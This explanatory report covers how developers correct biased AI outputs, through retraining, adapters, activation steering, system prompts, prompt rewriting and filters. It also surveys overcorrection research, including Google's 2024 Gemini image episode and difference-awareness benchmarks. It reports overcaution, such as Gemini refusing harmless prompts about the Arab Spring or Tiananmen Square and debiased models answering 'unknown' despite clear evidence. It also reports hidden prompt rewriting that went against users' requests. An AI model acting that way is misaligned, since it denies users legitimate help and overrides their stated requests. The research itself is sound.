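# Keeping corrective steering of AI model outputs narrow and temporary

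## What corrective interventions are and where they act

A corrective intervention is a deliberate change to an AI model, its instructions or its inputs to reduce a specific unwanted pattern in its outputs. Developers of chatbots and image generators routinely make such changes, which range from months of retraining to one sentence telling a chatbot to stop overusing a word. The unwanted pattern is often a social bias, but developers use the same tools to reduce rudeness, unsafe advice and clumsy prose.

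### Why developers intervene

A language or image model is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights so that the model's outputs resemble a huge collection of existing text or pictures, including its stereotypes. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, requested portraits of hospital staff from six freely downloadable image models and sorted the 15,000 results by hand. Every nurse was a woman. Three of the models drew every surgeon as a man, and two more drew over 90% of surgeons as men. The sixth, FLUX.1-dev, drew women in 77% of its surgeon portraits.

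Generated images can also be more skewed than reality. For *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four successive versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, and compared them with US labour statistics. The share of women was on average 20 to 31 percentage points too low, depending on the version. Women hold 48% of American science jobs but appeared in at most 18% of any version's pictures of scientists. Newer versions were not reliably more balanced. Men appeared in 77% of the images from the oldest version, 81% from the third and 70% from the newest. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) found that twelve language models also shared gender stereotypes about jobs when they invented people, although the severity varied considerably between models.

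### Where a correction can act

Researchers usually sort corrections by the stage at which they act. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) lists four stages: the model's inputs, its training, its behaviour while running, and its outputs. Sorting corrections from hardest to easiest to undo is more useful for a developer who may later want to remove one.

Changes to the training data are the hardest corrections to undo. *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two methods that developers can use before training starts, filtering out biased text and adding balancing examples. For every sentence about a doctor and his patients, they might add a copy about a doctor and her patients. They can also reweight the data so that some examples count more than others. The effect of any of these methods ends up in the model's weights,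 mixed with everything else the model learned, so the developer can undo the correction only by restoring the old data and training the model again.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as answers that avoid a stereotype. Instead of examples, the developer can use a reward signal, which scores each output, and train the model to produce outputs that score higher. Both methods change the model's weights. The developer can undo the changes by restoring a copy saved before the fine-tuning, but this also discards every other improvement made since.

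The Allen Institute for AI publishes intermediate copies of its OLMo 3 model, which makes it easier to see what undoing a change made in training would involve. After the base stage, the model is trained on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then with rewards for tasks that a program can check. Each stage starts from the weights left by the previous one. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had each saved copy write stories about workers of unstated gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female protagonist were 2.3 times as high after the first stage, 2.8 times after the second and 3.1 times after the third, while the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted. The researchers searched the example answers for a cause and found that female words outnumbered male ones by only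 7.7%, too little to explain the shift. Whether or not anyone intended the shift, a developer could not expect to reverse it just by deleting the surplus female words.

Fine-tuning is much easier to reverse when the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that runs alongside them. Detaching the adapter restores the original model. In *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026) reset the adapter at the start of every session, so no correction carries over to the next conversation.

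Activation steering leaves the weights alone altogether. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, and passes it to the next layer. Steering changes the model's behaviour while it runs by adding a chosen direction to those activations. To find the direction, developers commonly run the model on pairs of texts, one showing the behaviour they want and one showing its opposite, and take the average difference between the two sets of activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces this recipe to earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues. The simplest way to apply the result, set out in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), is a single addition:

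h' = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at the chosen layer, v is the direction (the steering vector), and h' is what the next layer receives. The new activations equal the old activations plus α times the steering vector. The number α sets the strength of the correction. A positive α pushes the model towards the wanted behaviour, and a negative α pushes it away. Setting α to 0 leaves the activations unchanged, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses that setting as its unsteered control run. Switching the correction off therefore requires no retraining, but it does require access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot lack.

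The formula adds the same amount everywhere. Suppose v has length 1, a stereotyped answer measures −2 along v, and the developer wants +1. Setting α = 3 achieves this, but it also moves an answer already at +1 to +4.

A large α can also damage behaviour unrelated to the stereotype. Such damage is an off-target effect, which is a change that a corrective intervention causes in behaviour the developer didn't mean to change. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, scoring fluency, mathematics, truthfulness and other abilities alongside the intended effect. For methods with adjustable strength, off-target effects generally grew with the intended effect. No steering method beat a well-written instruction on the intended effect without doing more damage overall.

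Corrections can also be written into a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation with a model. Anthropic uses one for the Claude models in its apps, and its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes several lines that look like corrections. One makes the model wary of humour built on stereotypes, "including of majority groups". Another requires equal treatment of politicians from every side, with answers that differ "only where the facts differ". The model processes these lines together with the user's message, and its weights don't change. Deleting a line removes the correction from the next conversation onward.

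That makes the system prompt a convenient place to fix problems after training. Anthropic reported that its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models had regressed in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and had room to improve on child safety, and that updates to the system prompt on claude.ai had largely fixed both problems. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, however, these updates do not apply to its API, so other companies whose software calls the models through the API do not get the fixes.

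A developer can also rewrite the user's prompt before the main model receives it. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* documents a tool that uses a language model to expand prompts for the Imagen image models. In Google's example, one line about a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat becomes a paragraph that adds details such as a tailored tuxedo and a bow tie. Google offers the tool to improve image quality, but it could also be used to add a request for people of varied race or gender. The tool is on by default for the models listed there, and software that calls them can turn it off for a single request by changing one setting.

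Prompt rewriting is easy to undo but hard to notice. The Imagen service returns the rewritten prompt only when the original had fewer than 30 words. Vandewiele and colleagues left commercial image generators out of their study partly because hidden additions to the prompt would have made the results harder to interpret. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) records similar complaints from outsiders about missing information after Google's Gemini drew racially diverse figures in historical scenes.

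Output filters act last, when a separate program scores the model's response and blocks it if the score is too high. They stretch the definition of a corrective intervention slightly, because they don't change the model, its instructions or its inputs. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes them as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. For hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content, Google's customers choose how likely or severe the harm must be before the filter blocks a response, and for recent Gemini models the default setting is off. Customers cannot turn off the filters for child sexual abuse material and certain personal data, so even with output filters, ease of removal depends on who controls the setting. These filters are also poorly suited to correcting stereotypes, because they can block yet another picture of a male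 surgeon but cannot produce one of a female surgeon.

The easily reversed corrections all leave the pattern in the weights, so the old behaviour may return when the instruction or filter is removed, unless a later round of training has corrected it.

### Three ways a correction fails

A correction can be too strong, it can act on the wrong cases, or it can stay in place too long.

Nobody can settle whether a correction is too strong without a stated target, and the right target is often in dispute. Anthis and colleagues give the example of search results for "CEO", where researchers disagree about whether to show equal numbers of men and women or match the proportions among actual chief executives. In the labour statistics that Gupta and Brown use, 31% of American chief executives are women. A model that drew women in half of its CEO portraits would meet the first target and exceed the second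 by 19 percentage points.

A correction can meet its goal on average and still cause errors in individual cases. For example, an instruction to vary the sex of the people in a picture may suit a request for "a surgeon" but give the wrong result for a particular, all-male historical group. Overcorrection is an error that a corrective intervention causes, either by pushing past its goal or, as with the historical group, by acting on a case that needed no correction.

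The opposite mistake is to miss cases that needed correction. Shen and colleagues compared a debiased version of the language model DeepSeek-R1-8B with the original, using a bias score on which lower is better. On ordinary story prompts, the debiased version scored 0.389 and the original 0.395, which is almost no difference. On prompts from a collection built to provoke toxic text, the debiased version scored slightly worse than the original, at 0.471 against 0.454.

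A correction that works well at first can outlive its purpose. Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's published prompts in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* and noticed that a line against the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" had been removed. Willison guessed that the newer model no longer overused them. The same line is back in the November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5. If Willison's guess is right, the need for a correction can lapse with one model and return with a later one.

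Leftover instructions can do harm as well as take up space. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026), which works from an extracted copy of the prompt, describes a rule that set how many searches to run for questions of different difficulty. The next version replaced the numbers with a request for as many searches as a good answer needs. Breunig suspects that newer models had followed the old numbers too literally. He bases this on comparing the two texts and has no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, because an instruction written strongly enough for a model that only partly followed it will have too much effect on a model that follows it closely. A correction can also go out of date when the model stays the same, since what counts as biased varies between periods and cultures, as Shen and colleagues stress.

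The three failures need different remedies. Lowering α will not fix a correction that acts on the wrong requests, and even a correction that acts only on the right ones needs someone to check later whether the problem remains. The following sections discuss these failures and then the law, where narrow tailoring (a close fit between a measure and its purpose) and sunset review (a scheduled inquiry into whether a measure is still needed) address similar problems, mostly in government actions.

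## Diversity prompts and historically false images

A diversity prompt is text in an image request that asks for people of varied race or gender. Users can write one, or the company that runs the image generator can add one without telling them. The practice became widely known in February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot drew racially diverse Nazi soldiers and commentators blamed a hidden diversity prompt, though Google didn't mention one in its explanation.

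### The Gemini episode

Google added image generation to the Gemini app at the start of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. About three weeks later, users of X began sharing absurd-looking pictures. The Associated Press reported images showing a Black woman as a US founding father and Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* also mentions a female pope. The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the images, so some users may have asked for exactly those images.

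Users also complained that Gemini would not draw white people. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* reports that the newsletter Stratechery found the chatbot seemed to refuse every request for a picture of white men. On Wednesday 21 February, Google's communications team replied on X that drawing a wide range of people was generally good but was "missing the mark here". The next day Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

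In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published on Friday, Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president in charge of Google's search engine, attributed the errors to two causes. First, the tuning meant to vary the people in Gemini's pictures "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

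The first cause is a plain case of overcorrection, and fixing it would not fix the second. When the Associated Press tested Gemini that Friday, the chatbot declined to make images about the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. These refusals had little to do with varying the people in a picture. Raghavan did not explain what had changed "over time" in the feature, which was three weeks old.

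He said Google wanted variety when someone asks for football players or a person walking a dog, since that user may well want to see a range of people. He added that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for.

The following Tuesday, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff that some of Gemini's responses had been "completely unacceptable". He promised new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. NPR reported that Google meant to relaunch within weeks, but it took six months. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced that images of people would return with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only in English and for paying subscribers. The announcement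 credited technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles". It did not explain how the new version would distinguish requests for generic people, such as a dog walker, from requests for historical figures, such as a founding father.

The episode has had a long political life, and a 2025 US presidential order on "woke AI" cites historical images of this kind.

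### Hidden edits to the user's prompt

Raghavan blamed "tuning" and did not mention rewriting prompts. Platformer stated as fact that Gemini had rewritten users' prompts to add diversity. Its writer had already seen ChatGPT do this to his own requests when OpenAI added the image model DALL·E 3. NPR took Raghavan to mean a fine-tuning error, which would mean the correction was in the model's weights.

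The word "tuning" fits both readings, since OpenAI used "tuned" for a change to the instructions that governed how ChatGPT rewrote prompts. Prompt rewriting is therefore a likely explanation with a clear precedent, but it remains an inference by outsiders. If they were right, Google could have deleted the faulty instruction in minutes. Google took six months to relaunch, but they could still be right, because Google had also promised extensive testing and changed the image model in that time.

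OpenAI was more open about its method. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), published four months before Gemini's failure, explains that ChatGPT rewrote each request before passing it to DALL·E 3. In an early trial, the people in the images tended to be white, young and female. OpenAI then had ChatGPT describe more diverse people, but only when the request did not specify what the people should look like. This condition is a simple gate, a test of whether to apply a correction in each case.

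The gate made mistakes. When one prompt asked for tiny potato kings in a palace of golden potatoes, the rewritten version put a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman among the potato citizens. Small additions could change more than the person. Adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park also changed the blurred scenery behind him.

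OpenAI knew how to make fewer of these mistakes. It scored several set-ups on how well the rewriting matched its intentions, using a scale that is meaningful only for comparing one set-up with another:

| Second rewriting step | Score with untuned instructions to ChatGPT | Score with tuned instructions to ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| By GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| By a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

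OpenAI launched with the set-up that scored 64.0 because a second step would have made the product slower and more complicated. Practical constraints may have played a part at Google as well. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that Gemini's problem could be solved with a lot of work, but that the people working on it probably hadn't had the resources to finish in time.

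### Why add variety at all

A request for "a surgeon" doesn't specify the surgeon's sex, race or age, so the model has to fill them in. If the prompt is left unchanged, the training data determines these traits, which is how several of the models in the hospital study described earlier came to draw only male surgeons. The result can also vary with the kind of request. The people DALL·E 3 drew for its trial users were mostly young women, but when OpenAI later tested the same model on prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person", 86% of the people were men, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025).

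Platformer gives a practical argument for intervening. A chatbot with users all over the world usually has no information about who is asking or whom they expect to see. If it shows several different people, the user is more likely to find a suitable picture on the first try. This argument doesn't depend on what share of surgeons ought to be women, so even someone who rejects every demographic target can accept it.

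Diversity prompts are suitable only when a request leaves race open, which is harder to detect than it looks. Neither "the founding fathers" nor "three construction workers" mentions race, but the founding fathers were specific people whose race is known. A prompt rewriter that only checks whether the user named a race will treat the two requests alike. To distinguish them, a system has to know when groups really differ, an ability that researchers call difference awareness.

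Hidden edits to a prompt can be objectionable even when the request is open-ended. OpenAI conceded that automatic rewriting can change a prompt's meaning, introduce its own biases and go against what the user wanted. It also acknowledged that the resulting mix of people might not match the population of any real place. OpenAI later wrote in the system card for its video generator Sora that "overcorrections can be equally harmful", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database.

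Showing users the rewritten prompt would answer part of this objection. Microsoft, which offers DALL·E 3 to business customers through its Azure cloud service, returns the rewritten prompt with each image but doesn't let customers turn the rewriting off.

### Measuring the cost to accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DoFaiR, a benchmark for measuring how much diversity prompts distort history when nothing restrains them. It contains 756 cases, 600 of them about race. Each race case names a historical event, a group of participants, the racial groups that took part and the one that predominated. The language model GPT-4o proposed the events, then filled in the answers from Wikipedia passages. Two volunteers checked 130 of the cases and judged about 93% of the answers correct.

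For each case, the researchers asked an image model to show the faces of representative people from the group. A program called FairFace then found the faces in the picture and sorted each one into one of seven racial categories. Two of the benchmark's measures matter most here, both averaged over all images:

involved-group accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / 7

diversity divergence = (number of groups shown − number of groups really involved) / 7

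Suppose everyone at an event was white, and the image shows white, Black and East Asian people. The image correctly includes white people and omits four of the other six groups, so its accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. It wrongly includes two groups, so its divergence is 2/7, or 29%, compared with an ideal of zero.

Readers can easily mistake the accuracy figure for the share of images that are correct. In the same example, an image containing only Black people would also score 5/7, because it wrongly includes one group and wrongly omits another. The measure is better for comparing set-ups than for judging a single model.

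Wan and colleagues tested two diversity prompts taken from earlier research. One asked for people from diverse racial groups. The other said that anyone could belong to the group in question, whatever their skin colour or race. These are the race results for DALL·E 3, including a remedy that adds historical facts to the prompt:

| Request | Involved-group accuracy | Diversity divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
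| No diversity prompt | 64.90% | 18.98% |
| "Diverse groups" prompt | 56.63% | 28.44% |
| "Diverse groups" prompt with retrieved facts | 68.55% | 14.95% |
| "Whatever their race" prompt | 56.39% | 31.01% |
| "Whatever their race" prompt with retrieved facts | 69.46% | 14.40% |

Multiplying the divergence by seven converts it to a number of groups. The average image contained about 1.3 racial groups too many without a diversity prompt and 2.0 or 2.2 too many with one.

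The extra variety was sometimes accurate. The diversity prompts increased the number of groups shown in 54.7% of the race cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those, or about a third of all race cases. In the other cases where the number of groups increased, the model presumably added some people who really had been there.

To produce these figures, the researchers added a diversity prompt to every historical request, and DALL·E 3 often followed it. The experiment reasonably imitates the first cause Google gave, but it can't measure how often a commercial product makes the same error, because a product may apply its correction more selectively.

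#### Why the ordinary images were already too diverse

The surplus of 1.3 groups without any diversity prompt is odd, but DALL·E 3's own prompt rewriting may explain it. Wan and colleagues used OpenAI's API with its default settings. If rewriting was compulsory there, as it is on Microsoft's service, it may have added hidden diversity prompts to the plain requests.

Hidden prompt editing can't be the only cause of low accuracy. The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open model that they ran themselves, with no chatbot rewriting the prompt. Without a diversity prompt, its involved-group accuracy on race was 63.70%, slightly worse than DALL·E 3's 64.90%. The two models could have reached similar scores through different mistakes, since the measure counts both missing and surplus groups.

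The method may have added to the surplus. If FairFace misclassifies just one face in a picture of a crowd, it can add a whole racial group to the count. The request for "representative people" may also have led the model to show a cross-section of people. Hidden prompt editing probably contributed too, but how much is unknown. Anyone with access to the rewritten prompts could check by counting how many mention race.

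#### Adding the facts

Wan and colleagues propose a remedy called fact-augmented intervention, which keeps the diversity prompt. A language model draws facts from Wikipedia passages about the people involved in the event and adds them to the image request. This raised accuracy above the level DALL·E 3 reached with no diversity prompt.

Accuracy depended on where the facts came from. When the language model relied on its memory instead of Wikipedia, accuracy was 66.09% with one diversity prompt and 60.89% with the other, the latter worse than with the plain request. Telling the model to think step by step gave 64.81% and 62.92%, but reasoning alone did not settle which instruction should take priority. A model could correctly work out who had taken part in an event and then plan how to change that group because the diversity prompt asked for diversity.

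The measured gains from retrieval are probably somewhat inflated. The benchmark's answers came from Wikipedia, and the remedy searched Wikipedia in the same way, so it had access to much the same pages as the answer key. It may work less well on events that Wikipedia covers poorly. Even with the facts in the prompt, the average image still showed about one racial group too many. Because every DoFaiR case is historical, the experiment can't show whether a system with this remedy would still produce varied images of surgeons.

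### False history without a diversity prompt

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) provide good evidence in *Synthetic History* that removing diversity prompts would not make historical images accurate. They asked three open image models for "a person" doing one of 100 everyday activities, such as listening to music, in one of ten periods between the 17th and 21st centuries. They generated ten images for each combination from each model, creating a collection of 30,000 called HistVis. None of the prompts mentioned race or gender, and the researchers ran the models themselves, so no company could have added a diversity prompt.

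The image models put headphones in scenes set in the 18th century, a vacuum cleaner in the 19th and a laptop in the 1930s. The researchers counted such anachronisms by having a language model list objects that would be out of place in each scene and write a yes-or-no question about each one. Three models that can process images then answered the questions for each picture by majority vote. Stable Diffusion 3 did worst, with at least one anachronism in 20% of its 19th-century images and 25% of its 1930s images. These rates are approximate, since the automated vote matched the majority of human judges only 75% of the time.

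The researchers' explanation is that the activity often affects the image more than the date does. "Listening to music" produces headphones because people wear them in modern photographs of that activity, and "in the 18th century" has too little influence to remove them. Similarly, if most training images of an activity show men, a model may draw men in every century.

The demographic results fit that suspicion, although they rest on a weaker standard. No census records who was cooking or praying worldwide in the 17th century, so De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared the images with GPT-4o's estimates. They checked such estimates against real statistics for education, farming and work since the 19th century, and GPT-4o was off by less than five percentage points on average. That check covered gender and continent but not race.

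Compared with these estimates, the FLUX.1 model drew too many men in most activities, including cooking, but too many women in 17th- and 18th-century education. All three models generally drew too many white people, especially in the earlier centuries, although scenes of religion and farming sometimes had too few. Much of this error is the opposite of Gemini's. Images of the past with too many white men are less likely to go viral, but they are also historically false.

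The researchers also made a small attempt to correct artistic style. Stable Diffusion XL tended to depict the past in engravings or black and white, so they prompted it to make photorealistic images and avoid monochrome. Engravings fell only from 93% to 83% of its 17th-century images. For the 20th century, the share of illustrations rose from 35% to 82%, the opposite of what they asked for. Since these prompts didn't reliably control style, developers shouldn't expect too much precision from prompts about race.

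De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić treat plausibility as one standard among several. They point to research suggesting that people accept diversity in generated images more readily when its context is open and authentic.

### Image models since 2024

In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator built into its GPT-4o model, and tested it for the Gemini problem under the heading "Ahistorical and Unrealistic Bias". The test used only prompts such as "The founding fathers", where everyone in the picture should share the same race or gender. The people matched expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. These scores can't be compared with the much lower ones in DoFaiR, which also includes events with mixed participants and marks each image on seven groups at once.

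The new generator also showed more varied people when the request didn't specify who they should be. White people made up 67% of the individuals it pictured, compared with 90% for DALL·E 3. When OpenAI ran each of these prompts 20 times, 85% produced more than one race, up from 52%. Men still made up 79% of the individuals. Historical accuracy and variety both improved, which suggests that the trade-off in DoFaiR came largely from applying one instruction to every request.

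OpenAI also decided that if a prompt specifies a race or gender, the model should follow it even when the result is historically inaccurate. Under that rule, a Black founding father is an error if the user asked for "the founding fathers" but correct if the user asked for a Black one. Some of the 2024 Gemini images might be acceptable under this rule, depending on their prompts, which the Associated Press couldn't verify.

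There is much less published evidence about the image models of 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can reason and search the web before it draws. This resembles Wan and colleagues' retrieval remedy and ought to help with historical requests. But OpenAI reports no measurements of demographic representation or historical accuracy for that model or for its successor, described in the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026). Its published tests of both models mostly cover content that breaks its rules, such as sexual or violent images.

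An informal check suggests that the original problem persists. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it*, from August 2026, compared ChatGPT's pictures for 11 neutral prompts with those for the same prompts plus an explicit instruction to avoid bias. The neutral prompts produced familiar stereotypes. The comparison used only 22 images, and the article describes it as illustrative. A proper retest could start with DoFaiR's 756 cases, but it would also need requests that leave open who should appear, because a model can do well on many historical cases by never varying the people it depicts.

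## Debiasing that erases relevant differences or reverses a bias

Overcorrection also affects what language models write and decide. A model taught to treat groups alike may do so even where law or fact distinguishes them, as Gemini did when it drew a Black founding father. An instruction to avoid bias can also increase the bias, reverse it, or change unrelated decisions.

### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

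Difference awareness is the ability to treat groups differently where facts or stated values call for it. Chatbots sometimes lack it even in plain matters of fact. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) report in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that Claude described military fitness requirements as the same for men and women, and that Gemini suggested the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China.

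The tests researchers use may encourage such answers. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group membership. One of these, DiscrimEval, treats age, gender and race as irrelevant both to approving a loan and to going on a date.

The researchers therefore built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each, or 16,000 in all. In each benchmark, half the questions call for distinguishing between two groups and half call for treating them alike. The model can pick either group or a third option, which is usually that the groups don't differ in the relevant way. Four of the benchmarks test facts and four embed values:

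| Benchmark | Basis | What a typical question asks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Religion | Facts | Which of two countries had a larger share of Christians |
| Occupation | Facts | Which group is overrepresented in a job |
| Law | Facts | Which group US law allows an employer to treat differently |
| Asylum | Facts | Which religious group has the better case for asylum in the US |
| Harmful assumptions | Values | Which of two assumptions about people would do more harm |
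| Offensive phrases | Values | Which of two phrases is more harmful |
| Affirmative action | Values | Whether to make more effort to bring a group into a job |
| Cultural appropriation | Values | Who should avoid wearing, for example, a war bonnet |

The legal questions show how equal treatment can be a mistake. A shop that bans headwear may refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, but US law requires it to make reasonable allowance for a hijab. A synagogue may consider only Reform Jews for executive director. One of the researchers, who has legal training, collected 66 situations from case law in which different treatment is lawful. Rewording each about 15 times produced 1,000 questions, so the benchmark covers much less law than its size suggests.

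People can reasonably reject the "correct" answers to the value questions. For an occupation in which Black Americans are underrepresented, the affirmative action benchmark counts "no additional effort is needed" as an error, although many people hold that view on principle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise users to choose the benchmarks whose values they share, and generally not to average the eight scores.

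#### The two measures

Scoring starts with a count of each kind of answer. On the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, A is the number of times the model picks the right group, B the number of times it picks the wrong group, and C the number of times it sees no difference. On the 1,000 questions that call for equal treatment, D and E count the times it wrongly picks one group or the other, and F counts its correct answers. The measures are:

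DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model recognises. CtxtAware, short for contextual awareness, falls when the model also draws distinctions where it shouldn't. Random guessing scores about one third on both. These invented counts show why both are necessary:

| Invented model | A | B | C | D | E | F | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
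| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No instruction | 600 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Told to avoid bias | 200 | 20 | 780 | 10 | 10 | 980 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| Always picks a group | 900 | 100 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

In the second row, the instruction makes the model miss most real differences, but the model's CtxtAware score improves because it rarely picks a group. The model in the last row has the best DiffAware score even though it gets every equal-treatment question wrong.

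#### What the models did

Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Google's Gemma 2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness benchmarks, but they rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but no better on DiffAware. The researchers suspect that DiffAware depends more on how developers fine-tune a model than on its general ability.

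They then tried four self-correction prompts, which ask a model to make sure its answer is unbiased, on three of the larger models. DiffAware fell in nearly every case. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now say that neither sex was. The main exception was the asylum benchmark, perhaps because the prompts made models more willing to recognise one group's claim instead of denying both. Prompts that encouraged difference awareness raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

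Scores fell much more on the value benchmarks than on factual questions, but those larger drops are harder to interpret. One prompt told the model that considering any protected characteristic was illegal, so a model that then declined to recommend affirmative action was arguably following the prompt. The smaller drops on factual questions are better evidence of overcorrection, because an instruction about bias doesn't change who works in an occupation.

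Models given a self-debiasing prompt often answer "unknown" even when the text supplies the answer. *Evaluating and Mitigating Social Bias for Large Language Models in Open-ended Settings* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2024) tested GPT-4o on such questions. In one, a grandson struggles with the app while he and his grandfather book an Uber, and the model must identify who was uncomfortable using the phone. With the self-debiasing prompt, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 98.2% to 57.2% for age, from 94.1% to 64.6% for race and ethnicity, and from 78.3% to 30.7% for religion.

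When the text gave no evidence either way, the same prompt worked well, reducing GPT-4o's bias score for age from 0.308 to the ideal of 0. Liu and colleagues therefore had the model decide whether a question contained enough evidence before applying any correction. With four worked examples, GPT-4o reached 99.4% accuracy on age questions and 97.5% on religion questions. The older GPT-3.5 did worse with this method when it had to write short answers, and its accuracy on age questions fell from 90.6% to 60.6%. The worked examples also closely resembled the test questions, and ordinary requests would probably be harder to sort.

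### Lack of ability or a shortcut

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models with low DiffAware scores can often recognise relevant differences, but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. A difference-awareness question requires a model to work out whether a group difference matters and then what to do about it. In what the researchers call fairness heuristic substitution, the model treats everyone alike instead. The term adapts heuristic substitution from psychology, which means answering an easy question in place of a hard one.

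Their remedy splits the task into two stages. The model first reads the question along with two principles from the philosopher John Rawls, one about equal liberty and one about helping the least advantaged. It must answer with a single word, "liberty" if group membership shouldn't matter or "difference" if it should. A second prompt then asks for an answer to the original question.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with four others on ten models: asking the question directly, asking the model to reconsider its answer, supplying Rawls's principles without the two stages, and supplying two solved examples from the same benchmark. The two-stage method had the best DiffAware score in 28 of 40 model-benchmark pairs. They used only the four value benchmarks, because a wrong answer about a fact may just show that the model doesn't know it. Their explanation is therefore untested on law,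 occupations and other factual matters.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna show both the gains and the cost. Overall accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly, including those that call for equal treatment:

| Benchmark | DiffAware, asked directly | DiffAware, asked to reconsider | DiffAware, two stages | Overall accuracy, asked directly | Overall accuracy, two stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
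| Harmful assumptions | 17.2% | 0.8% | 41.9% | 57.1% | 68.9% |
| Offensive phrases | 27.1% | 12.0% | 43.6% | 59.5% | 68.9% |
| Affirmative action | 76.8% | 24.8% | 89.7% | 60.4% | 51.9% |
| Cultural appropriation | 39.8% | 11.6% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 60.5% |

Asking the model to reconsider lowered its DiffAware score on every benchmark, so the problem that Wang and colleagues found in 2024 persists in a much newer model. The two-stage method raised DiffAware on every benchmark but reduced overall accuracy on affirmative action and cultural appropriation. Judging by the figures for affirmative action, the model wrongly picked a group in about 86% of the cases that called for equal treatment when it used the two-stage method, compared with about 56% when it was asked directly.

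Zhang and colleagues trace much of this to the first stage. Half the questions in each benchmark call for a distinction, but GPT-5.6 Luna answered "difference" to 96.7% of the affirmative action questions and only 10.6% of those on cultural appropriation. Most of the other models' answers were just as lopsided. The researchers describe this as moving the shortcut to an earlier step without removing it.

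They also replaced the model's first answer with the correct one. GPT-5.6 Luna's overall accuracy rose from 51.9% to 85.9% on affirmative action and from 60.5% to 82.3% on cultural appropriation. On the other two benchmarks, substituting either the correct answer or a wrong one changed accuracy little, so the model's final answer hardly depended on its first.

These results support only part of the rival explanation. The models can draw distinctions they don't draw by default, but they are still poor at judging when to draw them. Some of the gain in DiffAware comes from replacing one default with another, similar to that of the invented model that always picks a group.

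Zhang and colleagues also searched seven smaller models for the neurons, individual units of the network, that responded most strongly to each label. Switching off 100 of the "difference" neurons in each layer lowered DiffAware by an average of 14.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for randomly chosen neurons. When the models answered directly, the equal-treatment neurons were more active than the difference neurons in over 70% of cases in six of the seven models. This fits a default towards equal treatment, but it can't show whether the default is a shortcut or the answer that training taught the models to prefer.

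### Instructions that enlarge a bias

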